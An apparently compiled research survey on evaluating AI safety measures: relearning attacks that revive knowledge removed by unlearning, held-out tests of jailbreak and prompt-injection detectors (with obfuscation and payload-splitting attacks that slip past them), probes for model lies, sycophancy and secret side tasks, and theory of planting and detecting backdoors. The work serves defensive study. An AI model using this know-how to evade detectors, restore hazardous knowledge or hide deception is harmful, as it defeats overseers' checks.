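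Random folds are a suitable test for an attacker whose facts are a representative sample of everything removed. A real attacker is more likely to have a lot of material on one subject. That material would probably include facts from every random fold, including A, and the layered method is weakest against relearning A. The experiments do not show how the method would perform if each fold were a whole topic and the attacker had only some of the topics. They also do not show whether using whole topics reduces recovery in a language model, as using whole clusters does in the toy model.

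Other results suggest that splitting by topic may protect a language model less. Deeb and Roger split MMLU by groups of subjects, and recovery was still at least 88%. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on material from WMDP's biology domain revived removed knowledge in its cybersecurity domain. Neither study compared a topic split with a random split of the same questions, so the toy model's prediction is still open.

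### Shared topics or similar sentences

If chemistry questions can bring back answers about business, the two must share something other than subject matter, and researchers disagree about what it is. Much of the debate concerns *benign relearning*, in which harmless data that do not contain the answers restore knowledge that was removed.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that the relearning data have to be related to the target. In one experiment, they trained a model to forget everything about ten of TOFU's invented authors, then fine-tuned it on questions that never mentioned one chosen book by each author. The model named those books in over 70% of cases after brief unlearning and less often after longer unlearning. In another experiment, fine-tuning on general public articles restored a model's answers to hazardous WMDP questions, although the researchers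 had checked that the articles answered none of them directly. The average rating of the answers, scored from 1 to 10 by a language model, rose from 1.27 after gradient ascent to 6.2 after relearning.

Hu and colleagues also tested a small artificial case, in which a model memorised lists of common first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned them until it never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on the same lists, cut off after "Anthony". The model eventually produced the pair for every test prompt if the original lists had contained it seven times, but never produced it if they had contained it once. They conclude that relearning depends on how strongly two parts of the forget set are associated. Other fine-tuning texts had weaker effects.

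| Fine-tuning text | Share of prompts that produced the pair |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No fine-tuning | 0% |

The researchers take this as evidence that related text works better. But the Japanese text does no better than gibberish even though it includes the key name, while a list of women's names does somewhat better. So the form of the text may matter as well as its content.

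In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that a fine-tuning text's form matters more than its topic. They began with BLUR, whose designers had graded texts by topic and found that those closer to the unlearned material revived more of it. But the texts differed in length, and the model went through each one once, so longer texts also gave it more training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of training steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even the filler text "Lorem ipsum" revived about as much as passages about Harry.

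To separate topic from form, they had a model unlearn ten TOFU authors and tried to recover the authors' full names. They measured likeness of form by

similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one string into the other) / (length of the longer string)

"Cat" and "cart" differ by one edit, for instance, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

| Questions | Example | Average similarity to the target |
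|---|---|---|
| Target | Full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date | – |
| Same topic, different form | City in which that author was born, with the author's name in the question | 0.23 |
| Same form, different topic | Full name of the author born in Taipei on a given date | 0.45 |

The model consistently recovered more of the forgotten names when retrained on questions asking for other authors' names than when retrained on other questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it recovered names within a few updates on the first kind of question and none on the second. This happened even though the second kind contained the names the model had to produce.

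Yoon and colleagues also explain how this might happen. The target answers repeat a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", before giving the name. When the researchers measured the model's loss on the phrase and the name separately, they found that the loss on the phrase rose more during unlearning, so the method was mostly suppressing the phrase. Fine-tuning on other sentences with the same phrase restores the phrase, and the name returns with it. When the researchers reworded the target questions in varied ways before unlearning, the two losses stayed about equal. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, no names came back.

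The design does not fully isolate sentence form. The questions with the same form also ask for the same kind of fact: they give details about an author and ask for the name, while most questions on the same topic give the name and ask for a detail. Questions that ask for other authors' names in quite different words would show whether the wording or the kind of question matters. The similarity score also does not explain the Harry Potter result very well. All three texts revived knowledge, although they scored between 0.18 and 0.19, which is probably close to what unrelated English sentences score by chance.

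The experiment shows that a shared topic is neither necessary nor, after enough unlearning, sufficient for relearning. This may explain why whole-subject splits gave so little protection in MMLU, where questions on business and chemistry have the same multiple-choice form. An evaluator who holds out whole topics but keeps a single question format may not have separated the two sets by the feature that affects recovery. *Beyond Forgetting* found that fine-tuning on irrelevant samples did not recover removed knowledge, but this does not settle whether topic or form matters, because irrelevant samples can differ in both.

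### Tests that teach the answer again

A relearning test cannot show that knowledge survived unlearning if the fine-tuning data supply the answers, because a model that had never learned the facts would also learn them from those data. *BLADE* (2026), for example, fine-tunes unlearned models on the forget set itself and reports that its own method and a rival both perform worse afterwards. This is still a fair measure of how easily someone with the forget set can restore the knowledge.

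*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows how large the effect can be in image classifiers. It applied an earlier relearning attack to classifiers retrained without one class. These classifiers started with 0% accuracy on the missing class, and the attack raised it to between 39% and 86% for the ten classes tested. None of this gain can be recovered knowledge, because the retrained classifiers had never learned the missing class.

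Even when the fine-tuning data leaves out the target facts, a rise in accuracy may not show that the model already knew them. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictitious authors in TOFU. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model that predates TOFU and so could not have known the facts, on 100 to 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Accuracy rose significantly, although the researchers expected questions about different people to be independent. They attribute the rise to accidental regularities in the dataset. Some of it may also come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger allow for that by giving the original model the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model before comparing them.

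Prompts can carry information too. In an earlier test, an optimised string of 100 tokens, placed before each question, brought an unlearned model to about 55% accuracy on some 1,300 biology questions. Feng and colleagues calculate that specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. The string could therefore in principle contain the answers, though the calculation does not show that it did. In another experiment, they optimised a string on a model overtrained on the test questions and gave that string to the ordinary model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They treat this as evidence that the string injected knowledge, although the ordinary model may have known more than its usual answers showed.

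The scoring method also changes the result. With an optimised string, accuracy was 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. Relearning also tended to take fewer samples when the fine-tuning data matched the format of the unlearning data, which agrees with Yoon and colleagues' emphasis on form. Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information a test can inject and trying several answer formats.

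The most direct control is to apply the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the target. Yoon and colleagues did this with a model retrained without the ten authors. It never produced a target name, whether they fine-tuned it on text that shared the target's topic or its form, so re-teaching cannot explain the names that came back in their unlearned models.

Some recoveries are also too large to have come from knowledge in the fine-tuning data. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on just five samples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five samples cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, though they could restore the model's ability to use the question format. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, reports a similar effect in image classifiers,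 where accuracy on the forget set rose from about 50% to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on only the retained images.

If the knowledge survives in the old weights, one remedy is to discard them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a new, randomly initialised network to imitate an unlearned model's outputs and found that the new network resisted relearning.

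## Attack detectors tested on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of attack

A random split usually makes a test of an attack detector easier, although it can make a relearning test stricter. Developers build attack detectors mainly to catch jailbreaks and prompt injections. A *jailbreak* is a prompt worded to make a chatbot break its rules. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker plants in text a model will process, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will obey it.

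### Training a detector and splitting the data

Fomin trained linear probes in three steps:

1. Run a prompt through a language model and record one layer's activations at the end of the user's message. For Llama 3.1 8B, that gives 4,096 numbers.
2. Repeat this for about 105,000 prompts, each with the label "malicious" or "harmless".
3. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each of the 4,096 numbers a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious.

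The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. The developer shuffles the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains the detector on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Since the division is random, every sizeable dataset contributes prompts to all five parts.

In *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, the developer trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin's pool has 18 datasets. Two of them consist of attempts to extract a password from a model with the same instructions, so training on one would have prepared the detector well for the other. Fomin therefore merged them and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

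### Seventeen datasets held out in turn

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. This means the probe scored a random malicious prompt below a random harmless one 4 times in 1,000 in cross-validation and 88 times in 1,000 on held-out datasets. The drop was larger for the two smallest models.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets held out |
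|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. The differences between models also barely show in cross-validation, where every model scores at least 0.996.

Part of the drop may come from how Fomin combines the scores. The eleven datasets with only one class have no AUC of their own, so Fomin calculates a single AUC over all the held-out prompts. But each dataset's scores come from a different probe, and the best threshold varies widely between probes. A malicious prompt scored by one probe can therefore rank below a harmless prompt scored by another, even if each prompt falls on the correct side of its own probe's best threshold.

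Measuring accuracy on each dataset avoids comparing one probe with another, though it depends on using a threshold of 0.5 throughout. Six datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare new prompts from a familiar source with prompts from a source held out entirely. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Dataset | Contents | Familiar source | Source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
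| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so the small gaps in the last two rows mean little. The large gaps are harder to attribute to sampling.

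Probes tested on attack-only datasets excluded from their training caught between 42.8% of the attacks in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and 98.9% of those in InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in the output of software tools. These figures are specific to one model, and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. The average score is therefore a poor guide to how a probe will do on any particular new source of attacks.

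### Features that identify the dataset

The gap probably arises because probes rely on features peculiar to particular datasets, much as the crude detector in the twenty-families example relies on stock phrases. Fomin first checked whether such features exist. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% of the time using the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many features, few of which are active at once. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

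This shows that a probe could use the dataset's identity, but not that it does. To test that, Fomin compared the weight w that the full probe gives a feature with its weight w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset i is missing from the training data. The feature's retention is

r = minimum over i of w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w

A feature with a retention near 1 matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out, so almost all its apparent value came from that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5 for Llama and 22 (44%) did for Gemma. The cutoff is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give shares from 14% to 56% for Llama.

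Removing Llama's 14 unstable features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the unstable ones cause the gap. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, though it should have risen if the probe had used these directions only as a shortcut. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to identify attacks, which may be why none of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

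Single-class datasets make the shortcut especially easy, but they explain only part of the drop in accuracy. On five datasets that contain a fair number of both attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was held out of training.

### Three attack types withheld from training

Fomin's datasets differ in many ways at once. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated a single dataset of 5,441 prompts and so had more control over what changed between training and testing. Most of the prompts combine a task, such as summarising, with a short document and an inserted instruction. The instruction may be malicious or harmless, and may come inside the document or after it, so its position reveals little about whether it is malicious.

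Akhi trained DeBERTa-v3, a small text classifier, and tested it in two ways. On a random tenth of the training pool, it was right 100% of the time. The second test included three types of attack that were missing from the training data:

- obfuscation, where the attacker encodes the instruction or writes it backwards
- payload splitting, where the attacker divides the instruction into two pieces for the model to join
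- attacks in languages other than English

Accuracy on this test averaged 75.5% over three training runs. Calling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0%.

The 24.5-point drop cannot be attributed entirely to new types of attack, because the two tests also differ in how closely their prompts resemble the training prompts. In the random test, 70.1% of the prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt, so many were close to being copies. The second test used new documents, attack wordings and harmless instructions as well as new attack types.

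The results for each type, from a repeat of the experiment with nearly the same overall accuracy, help to separate the two.

| Type of attack | In training? | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction inside the document | Yes | 100% |
| Malicious instruction after the document | Yes | 100% |
| Payload splitting | No | 88.1% |
| Other languages (8 prompts) | No | 75.0% |
| Obfuscation | No | 18.2% |

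The classifier caught every attack of a familiar type even though the documents and attack wordings were new, so it didn't need near-copies to detect these types perfectly. Near-copies may have mattered more for harmless prompts, since the classifier wrongly flagged about a fifth of the harmless instructions inside new documents.

Obfuscation accounts for about nine in ten of the missed attacks, so the 75.5% figure is an average of very good results and one very bad one. It depends heavily on how many encoded prompts Akhi put in the test. It also reflects unfamiliar form more than unfamiliar meaning, because encoding a request to reveal a system's secret instructions doesn't change what is being requested.

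The failure looked easy to fix. After Akhi added 24 examples of obfuscation and payload splitting to the training data, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test containing the remaining attacks of those types and the harmless prompts. The gain also held for attacks built from encodings and phrases that were not in the 24 examples. Using more of the original training data or a larger classifier did not consistently improve results.

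Then Akhi tried harmless instructions in encoded form, using encodings that appeared nowhere in the dataset.

| Encoded prompts | Correct before the 24 examples | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmless | 92.0% | 9.3% |

At first the classifier labelled most encoded text as harmless, and afterwards it labelled nearly all of it as malicious. Its accuracy, averaged over the harmless and malicious classes, was 58% before and 53% after, which is not much better than guessing. A test that withholds types of attack but not the matching types of harmless prompt would have missed this.

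### Learned wording and learned harmfulness

Akhi's encoded prompts show a classifier reacting to form instead of intent. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness in probes that detect harmful requests. They trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset. Accuracy on a random fifth of the same data was above 98% for every model. They then tested the probes on new datasets. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the harmless training data.

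| Malicious training data | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

For a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions detected none of the HarmBench prompts. A probe that had learned nothing useful should be right about half the time, so scores near zero suggest that it had learned a consistent pattern that led to wrong answers. Grammar is one plausible explanation. If the malicious training prompts are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands, a probe could learn to treat commands as safe and then misclassify the harmful commands that make up AdvBench.

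These collapses are more severe than Fomin's, probably in large part because the training data came from only two sources, one for each label. Fomin trained a probe for the same Llama model on 16 datasets, and it caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out. The two studies' probes also differ in other ways.

Wang and colleagues then tried to separate the effects of wording and harm directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm should classify the new prompts as harmless. The Llama probe classified only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests more freely, the figure rose to 96.0%.

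The experiment is persuasive evidence that the probes depend on phrasing, but it has two weaknesses. The altered prompts seem to include versions of the probe's training prompts, and even a fairly good probe is likely to give a near-copy of a training prompt the same label. The researchers also report no results for harmful requests reworded in the same way. A probe that labelled all reworded text harmless would score 100% on this test, so the 96.0% score isn't evidence that the probe recognises harmlessness.

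Two further results support their interpretation. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored above 95% on most of the random splits, so those tests didn't require understanding harm. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process.

The language models themselves do much better than the probes when asked directly whether a prompt is harmful. Three models that Wang and colleagues tested this way were right at least 96.5% of the time on AdvBench, HarmBench and two harmless datasets. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post about tests run in early 2025, reports a similar contrast between general models and specialised detectors. Some detectors flagged harmless requests in jailbreak templates, including one for a hot chocolate recipe, but missed harmful questions asked plainly.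 The probes' poor results are therefore not evidence that the models lack the relevant knowledge, since the training data gave the probes an easier way to get the right answer.

### What a held-out dataset holds out

Each dataset has its own subjects, style, source and labelling rules. Holding one out removes from training only what no other dataset shares, so the difficulty of the test depends on how much the held-out dataset overlaps with the rest.

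*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives a clear example of a test that looks properly held out. PIGuard, a publicly available detector, had trained on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and code. None of the attack wordings in BIPIA's test half were in PIGuard's training data. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs, PIGuard caught 95.1% of these unfamiliar attacks, compared with 97.9% when the test also included BIPIA's training attacks. It caught only 2.1% on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, where the attacks are planted in the records that an AI agent gets back from its tools.

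AgentDojo also has different attacks, so Liu ran a more controlled comparison. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. Liu planted all 62 in product names in an online shop's records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records with a familiar instruction and 55.8% of those with an unfamiliar one. Only nine instructions were unfamiliar, so familiarity could still have helped slightly, but the surrounding text clearly mattered more. The best detector on both of Liu's agent benchmarks had been trained on structured tool output, and a search of five of its training sources found none of the test attacks.

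The choice of benchmark also changed which detector ranked first. Liu ranked 15 detectors on BIPIA and on AgentDojo. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.01, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. PIGuard came first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo.

Test examples on a held-out topic can still share the style of the training examples. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had a perfect AUC of 1.000 on lies about the other two. The researchers warn that the probes may have learned a surface structure that all three sets share.

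The name of an attack type is also not a reliable guide to whether a detector will catch it. The second version of a detector from the company ProtectAI caught 78.9% of the attacks that Akhi calls indirect injections, but only 8.0% of those in Fomin's pool. Fomin also held out whole categories of attack from the probe's training. Accuracy on the two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, was 71.1% when only one was held out at a time and 44.6% when both were, so training on one had helped the probe with the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy by a point or less compared with holding out single datasets, so training on other datasets in the same category had evidently helped little.

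Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset. These copies stay in the training data when one dataset is held out, so the accuracy on harmless datasets may be slightly too high.

Differences in labelling rules are the easiest to overlook. ProtectAI's detector caught all the password-extraction attempts in Fomin's tests and none of the plain harmful requests. It is designed to detect prompt injections, and a direct request for bomb-making instructions doesn't contain one, so these misses reflect a difference in definition rather than a failure to generalise. Definitions also differ for harmless questions inside jailbreak templates, which one company may want to block and another to answer. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* leaves such prompts out of its main score because their status is ambiguous. Before holding out a dataset, an evaluator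 should check that its labels follow the same rule as the training data, because otherwise even a detector that applied the training rule perfectly would be marked wrong on some prompts.

### Lie detectors on other kinds of lie

Probes that detect lies face a similar problem, and one study shows how much both the kind of lie and the labelling rule can matter. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. They added two less usual kinds of lie:

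- In *sycophantic* lies, the model drops its original answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.
- In *expectation-inverted* lies, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then goes against what the user expects, so the researchers count it as the lie.

Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 when tested on random folds of the kind of attack it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five ordinary kinds also did well on the other four, but their AUC on the two unusual kinds was about 0.55, close to chance.

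The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it usually ranked them the wrong way round. This is what we would expect if the probe had partly learned to recognise literal truth, because true statements were labelled as lies in its training data. The labelling rule could account for much of this result, but not for the failure on sycophantic lies, where the model really does change its earlier answer.

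A single probe trained on all the kinds of lie did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general representation of truthfulness that training on one kind of lie doesn't reveal. But the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind in its test, so its high scores don't show that it would detect a new kind. The researchers also warn that training on many kinds doesn't guarantee that it would.

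Varied training data can still help a great deal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 28 families of falsehood. The probes then detected AI agents secretly pursuing a side task, a setting outside the training data, with an AUC of 0.987.

### When a random split is the right test

Holding out a whole dataset is a poor test if the detector will mostly see material like its training data, as is often the case with harmless messages. When Fomin held out the Enron emails, the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of them, compared with 0.8% when it had trained on other Enron emails. A company screening its own email can collect examples before it deploys the detector, so the lower figure better estimates its false alarm rate. Using someone else's harmless text would be less informative, because a detector's false alarm rate can vary widely between kinds of text.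 One detector in Liu's tests flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo.

Attackers have more reason than ordinary users to change what they write, so an evaluator could test a detector on harmless messages drawn at random from the system's own traffic and on whole kinds of attack left out of training. This would estimate both the false alarms in normal use and the chance of catching a new kind of attack. Splitting both classes the same way gets at least one of these estimates wrong.

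Some developers face a known and fairly stable threat. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, compared probes on ten datasets of deceptive answers. A general-purpose probe trained on simple facts had an average AUC of 0.689. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The researchers recommend matching a probe to a particular threat instead of looking for a universal detector. A random split is a reasonable test for a developer who does this, although some of the near-perfect scores may come from quirks of the datasets that the real threat would not share.

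If attacks change gradually, frequent retraining can keep the training data close to the prompts the detector receives. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) collected ten months of dated prompts, harmless and malicious. A detector that used human labels for the first month and then retrained on its own performed as well as one trained with real labels throughout. A natural test for such a detector is to train it on prompts up to a certain date and run it on the prompts that came next.

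Random splits can mislead even a developer who uses them only to choose between detectors. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, compares detectors for requests about biological weapons. Some were separate models trained in full, while others reused a large model and retrained only its final layers. The partly retrained detectors had a clearly higher loss on validation data than fully trained ones that did equally well on the real test, which included unfamiliar disguises and attacks written by human testers. A developer who went by the validation loss would have wrongly ranked the partly retrained detectors lower.

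## A theory of backdoor detection that assumes a random trigger

The attack detectors in the last section learned from past attacks. A defender looking for a backdoor usually has none to learn from, because the trigger is secret and the model behaves normally without it. Whether detection is possible then depends on how the attacker picks the trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) modeled the problem as a mathematical game and worked out when the defender can win. The trigger in their game is a random target, and their positive results depend on that assumption.

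The defender has to judge a model together with one particular input, because a backdoor can be impossible to detect from the model alone. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect by examining the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that remain undetectable even to a defender with unlimited computing power. These results don't rule out checking each input as it arrives, which is a sufficient defense if the attacker gets only one chance to alter the model.

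### The rules of the game

The game concerns a class F of functions that map each input, a string of n bits, to yes or no. F might contain all the neural networks of a certain design, with "yes" meaning that the network blocks a message.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from F and a probability distribution D over inputs.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger, x*.
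3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. The two functions must give different answers on x*, but on a random input from D they may differ with probability at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a fresh random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. The right response is to accept the original function and reject the backdoored one.

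The defender can read the full description of the function and run it on random inputs from D, but never sees the other function for comparison. An attacker who breaks the limit in step 3 loses whenever the defender receives the backdoored function.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method of detection wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Formally, the method must satisfy, for every D and every f in F,

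E over x* ~ D of [ min over f* in F of P(defender wins) ] ≥ 1 − δ

The formula averages over the trigger but takes the worst case over everything the attacker chooses.

### Why the trigger has to be random

Christiano and colleagues explain the need for a random trigger with a class of functions that each accept exactly one input, like a combination lock. Suppose each lock opens for one of 10,000 four-digit codes, and D makes every code equally likely. Two locks with different codes respond differently only to those two codes, so ε can be as low as 0.0002.

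Suppose the original lock opens for 1234 and the random trigger is 5678. The original stays shut for 5678, so the backdoored lock has to open for it. The defender can therefore reject whenever the code opens the lock. This method fails only if the random code is 1234, so the defender wins 99.99% of the time.

If the attacker can choose the trigger, the best choice is 1234, the one code that opens the original lock. The backdoored lock has to stay shut for 1234, so the attacker supplies a lock that opens for some other code. The defender then sees a lock and a code that doesn't open it, but would nearly always see the same thing with an original lock and a random code. If the attacker picks both locks at random, the defender can do practically no better than guess.

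The order of the steps matters for the same reason. An attacker who saw the random trigger before choosing f could select the lock that opens for that code and win in the same way.

Real image collections contain exceptions of this kind. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, point out that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on ImageNet label it "tennis ball", although nobody planted a backdoor. They also planted a backdoor that looks natural, by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the classifier more likely to label them "cat". They argue that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They assume that the trigger affects the model's predictions more strongly than any other feature.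 Christiano and colleagues instead restrict how the attacker gets the trigger.

### With unlimited computing power, defence is as hard as learning

The main result uses the *VC dimension* of a class, which measures how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the size d of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The locks have a VC dimension of 1 because, for any one code, some lock opens and another stays shut, but no lock opens for two codes. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a commentary on the paper, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters.

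If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest confidence that any method can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Confidence approaches 1 if and only if ε becomes small compared with 1/d. The proof also gives explicit constants. Some method achieves at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that guessing always gives one half.

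For example, suppose d is 1,000. If the two functions may differ on one input in a million, the best guarantee lies between 98.5% and 99.95%. If they may differ on one in a thousand, it is at most 50.05%. The attacker can then take 1,000 inputs for which every combination of labels is produced by some function in the class, give them random labels, and flip only the trigger's label. A flipped random label is still random, so the defender can do little better than guess.

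VC dimension also determines how many samples it takes to learn a function from a class, and the defender's winning method is a form of learning. It adapts an earlier defence against poisoned training data:

1. Draw a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function received.
2. From this batch alone, predict the answer on the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat with many fresh batches and take a majority vote.
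4. Reject if the majority disagrees with the answer that the function actually gives.

When d = 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each batch has 200,000 inputs. A known prediction method has an error rate of at most d/(n + 1), where n is the batch size, so it errs on at most 0.5% of random inputs.

Suppose the defender has the backdoored function. The chance that a batch includes any input on which f and f* differ is at most 200,000 × 0.000001, or 20%. Most batches are therefore identical to what the original function would have produced, and they usually lead to the original function's answer on x*. The backdoored function gives the opposite answer, so the defender rejects it.

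The vote fails only if a quarter of the batches include an input on which the functions differ, or if a quarter of the predictions are wrong for other reasons. With 2,000 batches, the first has a probability below 0.005%, and the second has a probability of at most 2%. The chance of wrongly rejecting the original function is at most 1%. The coin toss makes the two cases equally likely, so the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time, which gives the 98.5% above.

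The batches have to be large enough to learn from but small enough to miss the backdoor, and both are possible only if ε is small compared with 1/d. The argument also depends on the trigger being random, because the 0.5% error rate is an average over inputs from D. A predictor that has seen a few hundred random codes will probably predict "shut" for every code. That is wrong for only one code in 10,000, but it is the one that the attacker would choose.

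### When the defender's time is limited

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, so it is impractical for large inputs. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n and of 1/δ. They call a class *efficiently defendable* if, for some fixed polynomial p, such a defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ).

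A class is *efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable* if a polynomial-time algorithm, given random labelled samples from any distribution, will very probably find a rule that is right on nearly all inputs. Using such an algorithm in step 2 makes the voting method efficient, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

The converse is false, at least in an idealised setting where functions can use a "random oracle", which returns a random bit for each new input. Christiano and colleagues built a class of functions whose outputs all come from the oracle, so they have no pattern and can't be learned efficiently. But any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function within the limit, and the defender wins by accepting everything. The researchers call this example somewhat contrived. They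 conjecture that an example also exists among ordinary functions that a computer can evaluate efficiently, but they haven't proved it.

Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and follows branches until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once and reject the input if it reaches a very deep leaf. For a tree with at most 1,000 leaves and a confidence of 99%, "very deep" means the path checks at least 17 different bits, and ε has to be below 10⁻¹⁰.

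This works because two trees that disagree on x* also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. If those leaves are at depths a and b, such inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total. That share can't exceed ε, so at least one of the leaves must be deep. A random trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf of the original tree, because each deep leaf covers very few inputs and the tree doesn't have many leaves. The deep leaf is therefore almost always in the backdoored tree. An attacker free to choose the trigger could pick one that reaches a deep leaf of the original tree.

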